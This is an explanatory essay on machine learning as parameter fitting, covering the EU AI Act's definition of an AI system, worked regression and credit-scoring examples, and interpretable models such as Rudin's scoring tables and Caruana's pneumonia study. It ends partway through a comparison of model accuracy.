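# Machine learning as parameter optimisation, and how far a learned system can be explained

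## How regression, classification and reinforcement learning fit the definition of AI

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out the numbers inside a program from data, instead of a programmer setting them by hand. The finished program takes an input, such as an e-mail or a chess position, and returns a quantity (regression), a class such as "spam" (classification) or an action (reinforcement learning). These three tasks cover most of what people now mean by AI. Even a chatbot performs classification, because it repeatedly picks the next piece of text from a fixed list.

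People ask for explanations of learned systems because nobody chose the parameters by hand, so nobody automatically knows why they have their values or why they lead to one answer rather than another.

### A delivery estimate with three parameters

A pizza shop wants to tell customers how long their delivery will take. It has records of a thousand past deliveries, with the distance, the number of orders that were ahead in the queue and the minutes the delivery took. Suppose it arrives at this formula:

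minutes = 10 + 4 × kilometres + 3 × orders ahead

The distance and the queue are the *input variables*. The 10, the 4 and the 3 are the *parameters*, the numbers set during training. The formula with those numbers filled in is the *model*. For a customer 2.5 km away with four orders ahead, it gives 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 minutes. The *system* includes the model, the app that collects the address, and a rule that adds five minutes as a margin.

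To choose parameters, the shop needs to measure how badly a given set predicts delivery times. For three deliveries in the records, the model predicts 32, 21 and 45 minutes, and the courier took 37, 20 and 43. The errors are 5, −1 and −2, their squares are 25, 1 and 4, and the average of the squares is 10. That average is a *loss*. The quantity that training makes small (a loss) or large (a reward) is the *objective*. If the shop raises the first parameter from 10 to 10.5, the loss on these three deliveries drops to about 9.6, so on this evidence the change is worth making. Training makes many such improvements or, for a formula this simple, finds the best values in one calculation.

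The shop trains the model on 800 of its records, the *training data*, and holds back the other 200 as *test data*. The loss on the test data measures the model's *generalisation*, which is how well it estimates deliveries it was not trained on. If the loss is 10 on the training data and 60 on the test data, the parameters probably fit chance patterns in the training data, and customers will get poor estimates.

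The same records can be used for classification. If the shop only needs to know whether a delivery will take more than 40 minutes, the model outputs a probability, say 0.7 for "late", and a cut-off turns that probability into a class.

Reinforcement learning applies when the shop wants software to choose which order the courier should carry next. The records do not contain the right answer, so the system has to try different choices, collect a reward (minus one for every minute a customer waits, for instance) and adjust its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation. The aim is to raise the *return*, which is the sum of present and later rewards, usually with the later ones discounted. A detour now may save twenty minutes three deliveries later, and a system that maximised only the next reward would not account for that saving.

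### What the definition requires

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organisation describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, defines "AI system" but not "AI". Since the OECD's Council revised the wording on 8 November 2023, an AI system has been defined as a machine-based system with explicit or implicit objectives that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence a physical or virtual environment. Under this definition, systems can vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

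The European Union copied this almost word for word into Article 3(1) of its 2024 AI Act, but moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (C(2025) 5053, 29 July 2025) is the longest official commentary on the article. It divides a system's life into a building phase before deployment and a use phase after it. An element of the definition need not be present in both phases, which matters most for the word "infers".

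**Objectives.** An explicit objective is one that the developer encodes directly. In paragraph 24, the Commission gives a cost function, a probability and a cumulative reward as examples. The shop's squared error is a cost function. Implicit objectives are harder to identify. *What is AI?* (2024), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, shows that the OECD removed the requirement that humans define the objectives. It gives the example of a language model that learns to imitate human writing, where the engineer may not know what objectives are implicit in the training text. "Objective" therefore has a wider meaning in the definition than in machine learning, where it means only the quantity that training optimises.

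Neither sense is the same as the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. The pizza model's objective is a small squared error, while its purpose is to tell customers when to expect their pizza. If the shop began to dock couriers' pay whenever they overran the estimate, the purpose would change but the model and its objective would stay the same.

**Inference.** In machine learning, inference usually means the step from an input to an output, such as from 2.5 km and four orders to 32 minutes. The European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, so that it also covers the building phase, in which the system derives a model from data. On this reading, the important inference in the pizza shop happened when training produced the parameters 10, 4 and 3. Any spreadsheet can do the arithmetic that follows. The Commission calls the capability to infer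 an indispensable condition, and nearly every argument about what counts as AI is about this capability.

The **autonomy** requirement excludes only systems that are operated entirely by hand. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets it if the system then produces an output that no person exactly specified or manually controlled. The delivery-estimate system does this, so it meets the requirement.

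**Adaptiveness.** The Act says that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that stops learning can still count as AI. A system that keeps learning is harder to vouch for and explain. Suppose the shop refits its model every week and the 4 minutes per kilometre becomes 4.6. The same customer with the same queue now gets a different answer, and last month's explanation no longer describes the model. *What is AI?* points out that later adaptation may invalidate assurances about safety and performance that held on the day of deployment. The developer would need assurances for all future versions under all possible future data, which are much harder to supply.

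**Outputs.** A prediction, for the Commission, is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests an action, and it turns into a decision as soon as software applies it automatically. So the model alone does not settle which kind of output a system has. A "late" probability of 0.7 is a prediction on the manager's screen, a recommendation if the app suggests calling a second courier, and a decision if the app calls one. (The Commission also tries to rank the outputs by human involvement. It puts predictions at the bottom and then describes decisions as involving no human at all, which is hard to square.)

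With the elements in place, the three tasks map onto the definition as follows.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What training optimises | Output named in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Input variables: distance, orders ahead | A quantity: 32 minutes | A cost function, such as the average squared error, made small | Prediction |
| Classification | Input variables, often the same ones | A probability for each class, then a class: 0.7, "late" | The probability the model gives to the classes that really occurred, made large | Prediction; recommendation or decision once something acts on the class; content when the classes are pieces of text |
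| Reinforcement learning | The current situation: orders waiting, where the courier is | An action: take the order for the station first | The cumulative reward, made large | Decision, or recommendation if a person has to confirm it |

The Commission's three examples of explicit objectives correspond to the three rows. The Commission does not make this pairing itself, and the pairing is not strict, because minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising a probability if the errors follow a bell curve. Machine learning also includes tasks that fit none of the rows, such as the Commission's example of software that groups similar chemical compounds without anyone having labelled them. Generated content does fit, as the Commission partly acknowledges when it remarks that such content can be regarded technically as a sequence of predictions or decisions.

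### Systems that do not learn

For most purposes, knowing that a system learned its parameters is enough to count it as AI, but a system can also meet the definition without learning. Recital 12 of the Act, part of the commentary that precedes the articles, lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning. The European Commission gives the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Their builders wrote down doctors' knowledge as rules, and the program chained these rules together to get from a patient's symptoms to a conclusion. Such a system counts as AI although it learned nothing from data.

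The boundary is unclear here. The same recital excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", yet an expert system's rules also come from people. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, pointed out this contradiction in its review of the draft guidelines and complained that the Commission's examples lacked any obvious underlying logic.

Two commentaries on nearly identical definitions of AI reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of chess program. This classical design looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply (the minimax method) and scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. In paragraph 48 the Commission treats it as a classical heuristic and places it outside the definition, although in paragraph 39 it lists search among the techniques that qualify. *What is AI?*, a post that does not necessarily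 reflect the OECD's official views, uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how a hand-built AI system can get its intelligence from reasoning. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of the game, and its good moves came largely from its capacity to reason about how the game might continue.

### Whether a regression counts

Learned systems have caused the sharper dispute, though they would be expected to be the easier case. The dispute arises because paragraph 42 of the guidelines mentions linear regression (the method behind the pizza formula) and logistic regression (its counterpart for classification) among the methods that fall outside the definition of AI.

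The sentence is badly worded, and a reader can take it to exclude regression models as such. It excludes systems that "improve mathematical optimisation", or that accelerate and approximate well-established optimisation methods, and it gives the two kinds of regression as examples of those methods. The next sentence encourages this reading. It says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats long-established use as an indication of that. Data Protection Report noted that banks and insurers commonly use regression to score borrowers and to underwrite life and health insurance. On this reading, many systems that would otherwise carry the duties for high-risk AI would fall outside most of the Act.

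ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues for a much narrower exclusion. It responds to the February 2025 version, but the July text keeps the sentences it criticises. In paragraph 45, the Commission distinguishes between adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently and adjustments to its decision-making model. A regression that helps decide who receives a public benefit involves the second kind, so on ICCL's reading the law still covers it. ICCL also disputes the Commission's reasons for the exclusion. Recital 12 says that a system transcends basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL argues that any one of the three should suffice, however long the method has been in use.

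ICCL's argument is stronger, and the Commission's own examples support it. One is a weather simulation in which a learned model approximates the behaviour of clouds so that the forecast runs faster. Another is a satellite network that allocates bandwidth with a learned model and performs about as well as established methods. In both, the learned model replaces a calculation that engineers already knew how to do, whereas a credit score does not. The Commission also says in paragraph 46 that basic data processing involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Fitting a regression to past borrowers does involve learning, as the Commission describes supervised learning in paragraph 33, because it uses labelled examples to produce a mapping from inputs to outputs. Some of the confusion may come from treating regression as an optimisation method, when it is a kind of model whose parameters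 an optimisation method finds.

Paragraph 49 has a different test, under which a system falls outside the definition if a "basic statistical learning rule" could achieve the same performance. The Commission's examples are predictors that always give the historical average share price, or that use last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. ICCL also finds performance a strange criterion, but it can at least be applied. The three deliveries above took 37, 20 and 43 minutes, about 33 on average. Always promising 33 minutes would give an average squared error of about 95 on those three, against 10 for the formula with distance and queue. The test therefore does not exclude the formula, if by "basic rule" the Commission means an average.

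It does not define the term, though, and there is no natural mathematical cutoff. The average is the solution to a regression problem with no input variables, because it is the single number that minimises the squared error. The Commission excludes that case, but it differs only in degree from a regression with fifty input variables. *What is AI?* likewise describes a continuum with no clear red line, and adds that a simple system can still carry risk, even if assuring its safety may be easier.

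The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. On 19 May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026) reports that a system must still qualify as an AI system before the high-risk rules can apply to it. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives their expected start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable that Parliament has kept up to date, notes that the EU amended the Act in 2026. A lender with a logistic scorecard would be unwise to rely on paragraph 42, and should read Article 3(1) in the amended text and check for rulings.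 Data Protection Report recommends first asking whether the use is prohibited or high-risk, and only then whether the tool might fall outside the definition.

### What an explanation may be about

One of the OECD's principles says that, where feasible and useful, those who build or run an AI system should give the people it affects plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, so that they can understand the output. But "why did it do that?" combines several questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered. Philosophers of science have distinguished these questions, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) collects the main distinctions.

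Søgaard (2023) separates two kinds of ignorance. One is *inference opacity*, which means not knowing why a model gives a particular output for a particular input. The pizza model has none, because its 32 minutes is the sum of 10 for the kitchen and the doorstep, 10 for the distance and 12 for the queue. Each step in a network with a billion parameters is no harder to understand, and one could print every multiplication, but no person could take in the whole printout.

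*Training opacity* means not knowing why training on these data produced these parameters. Anyone with the shop's records can redo the regression and get 10, 4 and 3 again, if those were the best values. But suppose the shop had used a procedure that starts from random numbers, corrects them a little after each small batch of deliveries and stops after an hour. The result may then depend on the starting numbers and the order of the batches. If nobody recorded either, nobody can fully retrace how the 4 came about, even though the model has only three parameters and is easy to apply. Conversely, a spam filter may store, for each of a million words, how often the word occurs in spam. Anyone can check a single entry by counting, but the filter may reject a long e-mail because of thousands of entries together, which are too many for a person to survey.

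Technical illiteracy and corporate or state secrecy can also make a system a black box, as well as complexity, according to a 2016 paper by Burrell that Doboszewski and Elder cite. Their example of secrecy, which they take from Rudin, is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that it is simple enough to understand, but it is a black box because it is proprietary and outsiders lack access to it.

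Boge (2022) makes a different distinction, between *how* a network learns and *what* it has learned. Even when a model has only three parameters, reading them may not show which pattern in the world it has captured. Four minutes per kilometre, or 15 km/h, might reflect traffic, hills, or a manager who sends the slowest courier on the longest trips. Each of these would leave the same 4 in the formula, so the shop can see exactly how the model uses distance and still not know what distance is standing in for. To find out, it has to learn something about its couriers and streets. The difficulty is worse in a large network, because the pattern may be a combination of input variables that nobody has a name for.

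Customers and regulators probably care most about what the system will do next. Suppose an order comes in from 12 km away on a snowy evening, and the records contain no deliveries in snow and none beyond 6 km. With an empty queue, the formula gives 10 + 48 = 58 minutes, with no sign that this estimate is less trustworthy than the others. A few trial runs in the snow would help to check it, but a full account of the arithmetic would not.

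Some philosophers go further and hold that one can trust a model without understanding it at all. Doboszewski and Elder quote Durán and Jongsma, who hold that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder are more cautious about astronomy. They argue that astronomers should rely on machine learning for images of black holes only where other methods provide independent checks on the result. The pizza shop gets such a check with every delivery, because it can see how long the delivery took. A court that scores defendants may wait years for a check, and it never learns what the people it kept in custody would have done if released.

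## Fitting a regression or a classifier and reading its parameters

The pizza formula came with its parameters already set. Before we ask what parameters explain, it helps to fit some to data small enough to check by hand.

*What is Machine Learning?*, an introductory post by the researcher Neil Lawrence, says that a fit depends on the choice of input variables, class of function and parameters. People make the first two choices before training, which sets only the parameters. Anyone who reads the parameters afterwards has to take those two choices as given. The post gives the example of forecasting the winning pace in the Olympic marathon. The runners got lost in 1904, so an input variable called "lost" would account for that year's slow time, but it would not help a forecast because nobody knows in advance who will get lost.

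### Three flats and a straight line

Three flats have 1, 2 and 3 rooms and rent for 2, 3 and 5 hundred euros a month. Someone decides to describe them with a straight line:

rent = a + b × rooms

The intercept a and the slope b are the parameters. The loss is the average squared error, as for the pizza deliveries, and its usual name is the *mean squared error*:

loss = [(2 − a − b)² + (3 − a − 2b)² + (5 − a − 3b)²] / 3

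The line with the smallest loss is the *least-squares* fit. If a and b are both zero, the line predicts that every flat is free, and the loss is (4 + 9 + 25) / 3 = 12.67.

*Gradient descent* starts from a poor guess like this one and improves it step by step. At each step it needs the gradient, which tells how fast the loss changes as each parameter rises. For the intercept, that is twice the average error, where the error is the prediction minus the rent. For the slope, it is twice the average of error times rooms. At the starting point the errors are −2, −3 and −5, so the first number is −6.67. Multiplied by the rooms, the errors become −2, −6 and −15, so the second is −15.33. Both are negative, which means that raising either parameter lowers the loss. The procedure moves each parameter against its gradient, scaled by a step size that somebody chose, here 0.1:

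a = 0 + 0.1 × 6.67 = 0.67

b = 0 + 0.1 × 15.33 = 1.53

The new line predicts 2.20, 3.73 and 5.27, and the loss has dropped from 12.67 to 0.22. With a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first step would overshoot and raise the loss to 18.8, and later steps would raise it further.

Fitting a straight line does not require gradient descent. The loss is smallest where both gradients are zero, and solving those two equations gives an intercept of 0.33 and a slope of 1.5, with a loss of 0.056, the lowest any straight line can reach on these flats. Neural networks have no such direct solution, so fitting them relies on gradient descent.

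The loss settles long before the parameters do. After two steps the loss is 0.067, close to the minimum, but the intercept is 0.59 and the slope is 1.37. After a hundred steps the intercept is still 0.36. Someone who stopped training after two steps would have a line that predicts well, but would report that a room costs 137 euros, when the best line gives 150 euros.

### What the slope does and does not claim

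The slope means that, among these flats, each additional room goes with 150 euros more rent. The predicted rent for the two-room flat is 33 + 2 × 150 = 333 euros, with no hidden steps. The intercept of 33 euros only sets the height of the line, since nobody rents a flat with no rooms.

The slope does not claim that a landlord who puts up a partition wall, and so turns two rooms into three, can charge 150 euros more. Suppose the three flats measure 30, 45 and 75 square metres. Their rents are then exactly the floor area divided by 15. If someone adds floor area as a second input variable and refits, least squares gives it a coefficient of 0.067, or 6.67 euros per square metre, and the coefficient for rooms falls to zero. The flats and the rents are the same as before, yet a room has gone from being worth 150 euros to being worth nothing. (The new fit has no error at all, which proves little.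 With three parameters it would have fitted these three flats perfectly whatever they cost.)

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the same warning about their models of hospital patients. The models accurately explain their own predictions, but they rest on correlations, and some of their terms would change if one added or removed other input variables and retrained. People outside the data team are likely to read causes into them anyway. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model, while the decision-makers want to know what would happen if they intervened. Answering that question takes more than a coefficient. It requires an experiment, such as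 building a few partition walls, or assumptions about causes that the rent records do not contain.

### A probability of default

A bank wants the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. A weighted sum such as the rent formula will not do as it stands, because it can come out at 7 or at −2, and a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. *Logistic regression* gets round this by using the weighted sum for the *log-odds*. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose training has produced:

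log-odds of default = −3 + 1 × missed payments + 0.5 × open loans

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). An applicant with two missed payments and two open loans has log-odds of −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, and therefore a probability of 0.5. A third missed payment raises the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

Each missed payment multiplies the odds by about 2.7 for every applicant, but the change in probability depends on the applicant's starting probability. For this applicant, a missed payment adds 23 percentage points. For someone with no open loans and a clean record, the first missed payment raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, which is 7 points. The parameter therefore has one exact reading, but it is in terms of odds, which few loan applicants use.

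Training uses the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one past borrower is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave default a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the borrower defaulted and 1.31 if the borrower repaid, since the model gave repayment only 0.27. Confident mistakes produce larger losses, such as 4.6 when the model gave default 0.99 and the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the coefficients to make the average loss over all past borrowers small. Gradient descent can't use the number of wrong classifications as the loss, because a tiny change in a coefficient usually leaves that number unchanged and so provides no direction to follow.

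No formula gives the best coefficients directly here, but the gradient has the same form as before. For each coefficient, it is the error times the input, averaged over the examples, where the error is now the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment).

### From a probability to a refusal

To turn this prediction into a decision, the bank has to weigh the two mistakes it can make. Suppose a default costs it four times as much as wrongly refusing someone who would have repaid. If p is the probability of default, lending has an expected cost of 4p and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which is whenever p is above 0.2.

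| Missed payments | Open loans | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | Lend |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | Lend |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 | Refuse |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | Refuse |

People set this threshold; it was not learned in training. If the bank's managers decided that a default costs nine times as much as a wrong refusal, the threshold would fall to 0.1 and the applicant in the second row would lose the loan, although no parameter had changed. A refused applicant who hears only about missed payments and open loans therefore gets only part of the explanation, because the decision also depends on the four-to-one ratio. That ratio is based on what the mistakes cost the bank, and an applicant who loses a house purchase over a wrong refusal would probably have chosen a different one.

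Using the threshold also assumes that the probabilities are right, meaning that about one in five applicants with a predicted default probability of 0.2 default. The bank can check this only for the people it lends to, just as a court can check its scores only for the people it releases.

### When the parameters mislead

With so few parameters, reading them might seem safe. But suppose that somebody merges two spreadsheets and the number of rooms ends up in the rent data twice. The model is now:

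rent = 0.33 + b₁ × rooms + b₂ × rooms

The coefficient pairs (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (10, −8.5) all give the best possible fit to the flats, because only the sum of the two coefficients affects the predictions. The second column has no effect on the predicted price under the first pair and lowers it under the third. The fitting procedure determines which pair the analyst sees. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each column a coefficient of 0.75, while a procedure that penalises the number of non-zero coefficients would keep one column and drop the other.

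The three versions give the same predictions only when the two columns contain the same values. If a clerk types 3 rooms in the first column and 2 in the second, the versions predict rents of 483, 333 and 1,333 euros.

Real data rarely contain identical inputs, but they contain many closely related ones, such as number of rooms and floor area, or income and education. One set of coefficients then fits best, but often by so little that a few different records would have produced another set. Large coefficients with opposite signs on related inputs are one symptom. Refitting the model on random halves of the data reveals the problem more reliably, because unstable coefficients vary widely or change sign while the predictions barely change.

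The safest remedy is to read related inputs as a group. Caruana and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 and in the last 3, which added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. Together they add about 1.1, which triples the odds, and the plain reading is that this patient has been in hospital a lot. It would be a mistake to ask why stays over 12 months matter more than stays over 6.

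### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of misleading parameters involved no arithmetic oddity at all. In the mid-1990s a large research project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, as Caruana and colleagues recount. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.)

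The team nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients, because a weaker model trained on the same kind of data had learned a misleading rule. The model consisted of if-then rules, and one of them said that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors they consulted thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital and on to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a model had sent them home as low-risk, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

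Test data would not have exposed this, because the patients in the test set had received the same care and the asthma rule improved the predictions there too. A doctor could find the problem only because the rule was readable.

The neural networks and the logistic regression had both learned that asthma lowers risk. The team could have corrected this in the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the networks would have advised against admitting them. In the logistic regression, the researchers could see the asthma coefficient and change it from negative to zero or a positive number.

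That repair has two problems. Nearly all the asthmatics in the records got intensive care, so the risk for asthmatics who don't get it can't be estimated from the records, and the new coefficient has to come from a doctor's judgement. The inputs also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, whose coefficients may reflect some of the same pattern even after the asthma term is removed. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model to 14,199 of the project's patients, it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that the latter two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

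Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they actually get. The model becomes dangerous when someone uses it to choose that care.

### Models that people can read

Rules and logistic regressions are among the models that a person can follow from input to output. Three forms of such models are common for tabular data.

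A **decision tree** is a branching series of questions, each about one input variable. The bank's lending rule would fit in a small one. Has the applicant missed two or more payments? If so, refuse. If the applicant has missed one, refuse anyone with two or more open loans. If none, refuse anyone with four or more. The explanation of a refusal is the path that led to it. Classical training methods grow a tree greedily, by choosing the question that helps most at that moment, then the next, and pruning afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such methods may end up with 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. Her alternative puts size into the objective:

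loss = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of conditions

When λ is 0.01, a further condition must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best tree under such an objective is a hard search problem, and much of Rudin's research is about making it feasible.

In a **scoring table**, the coefficients are small whole numbers that a person can add up without a computer. Doubling the bank's log-odds formula produces a table that gives two points per missed payment and one per open loan, and the bank refuses the loan at four points or more. This gives the same decisions as the formula with its threshold of 0.2. Rudin notes that rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression tends to lose accuracy, so her group's RiskSLIM algorithm searches directly for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty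 for every non-zero coefficient. For released prisoners, it found a table with five items. Four of them, such as having two or more prior arrests, add a point, and being released at 40 or older subtracts one. A score of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. These probabilities match the two in the loan example because the scores are log-odds shifted by one.

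An **additive model** replaces each coefficient with a curve:

log-odds = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + …

Each curve can take any shape that fits the data, and because the model only adds up their values, a person can look at the curves one at a time. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A single coefficient for age could not represent this shape. The heart rate curve looked so strange that the researchers checked the data and found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had entered normal rates as 0.

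Additive models have trouble with *interactions*, where the effect of one input depends on another. A lift may be worth 100 euros a month to a tenant on the fifth floor and nothing to one on the ground floor, and no sum of a lift curve and a floor curve can express that. The models of Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for a few pairs of inputs, each of which can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, selected during training. The *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, is a widely used implementation of this design.

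None of these forms guarantees readability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, counts additive models as highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and finds them hard to read when there are many classes. The hospital-readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Its developers recommend sorting the terms by their contribution to one patient's risk. This helps explain that patient's result, but hardly anyone will read the whole model. Trees stop being readable sooner. The most accurate tree methods average hundreds of trees (a random forest) or add them up so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones (boosted trees). A single tree is easy to follow, but the output depends on all of them.

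### Rudin's case for using them

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment, should rely on models like these wherever possible. The usual alternative is to train a black box and then a second model that explains it. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, Rudin reasons, it could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person reading it does not know where. A readable model needs no second model, because people can follow its calculation directly.

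That argument is sound, but it would not persuade a hospital to use a readable model that predicted fewer deaths correctly. Rudin's larger claim is that readable models are usually no less accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy and readability *necessarily* trade off against each other. For tables with meaningful input variables, she finds little difference in performance between logistic regression and a neural network once someone has prepared the data properly, and a readable model helps people prepare it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

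Her most quoted example is COMPAS, a secret program that scores defendants using more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a short rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The rule list and COMPAS are about equally accurate on data from Broward County in Florida. The short list also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, well over half of all COMPAS questionnaires contain an error. Judges may also not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, whereas anyone can see what the rule list leaves out.

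But a tie with COMPAS reveals little about neural networks or boosted trees. Rudin herself points out that experts designed COMPAS and that no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it. A credit-scoring contest that the company FICO ran in 2018 is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the readable entries and the others.

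Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She concedes that the stronger rule could discourage companies if legislators applied it too broadly, since a very short list of rules is hard to sell. Readable models also take more expertise and computing time to build. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build them. The weaker proposal would at least make them try, and it seems hard to object to.

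### Many equally accurate models

Rudin uses the *Rashomon effect* to explain why we might expect a readable model to be as accurate as a complicated one. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The effect is named after the film in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* is her term for all the models whose accuracy is within a given distance of the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model that is both readable and accurate.

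The doubled column of rooms is a small example, with infinitely many coefficient pairs that fit equally well. Neural networks that perform equally well can also differ internally. Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which Rudin takes as a sign that large Rashomon sets are common. Rudin argues only that a large set probably contains a readable model, which is a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee that it exists.

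The Rashomon effect also limits what an analyst can learn from reading a model's parameters, since the model may be one of a hundred that are equally accurate. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar performance can display markedly different patterns. A bank with two equally good scoring tables could refuse the same applicant for missed payments under one and for a short employment history under the other. Both explanations would be faithful to their models, but neither would show that the stated reason is why such people default, and the choice between them could depend on the taste of whoever built the model. Rudin sees an advantage in having several good models, since experts can choose the one that makes sense to them. That helps when the experts are right, as the doctors were about asthma, but it also allows an organisation to pick the model with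 the most presentable reasons.

### Images, speech and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy covers data "with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features", by which she means input variables such as age or prior arrests. The pixels of a photograph are not such features. A coefficient for the brightness of one pixel means nothing, because a cat may be on the left of one picture and on the right of the next. A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but its effect depends on the words around it. In a film review, "not" and "bad" each suggest a poor opinion, but "not bad" suggests a fairly good one. Adding a term for each pair of words would handle that phrase, but not irony that builds up over three paragraphs.

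*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, lists three conditions under which greater complexity can help: the function to be learned is complex, the data are spread widely over the possible values, and there are enough data to support a complex model. Large collections of images, recordings and text meet all three. For speech and text, including the chatbots that most people now associate with AI, no known readable model comes near the accuracy of a large neural network.

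Rudin's group has a partial answer for images, which is to add a layer to a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, the network scores how closely its head resembles a typical clay-coloured sparrow's head, does the same for the throat and feathers, and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that this is about as accurate as the same networks without the extra layer. The last step is as easy to read as a scoring table, but the similarity scores come from the many ordinary layers underneath, so a reader still can't tell why the network scored two throats as similar.

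### The accuracy comparison in 2025 and 2026

For tables, the argument has moved on since 2018, and the evidence no longer points one way.

Several studies support Rudin. In the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, ahead of boosted trees at 0.849 and random forests at 0.846. On readmissions it practically tied with boosted trees. The pneumonia table in the 2015 paper lists no neural network, but elsewhere the paper reports that the 1990s networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, which would put them level with the additive model or slightly ahead. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared additive models with black boxes more broadly. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call the results strong evidence against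 the supposed trade-off. An earlier comparison of five additive models with six traditional methods, which its authors summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found no strict trade-off. Most of the same people worked on both comparisons, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

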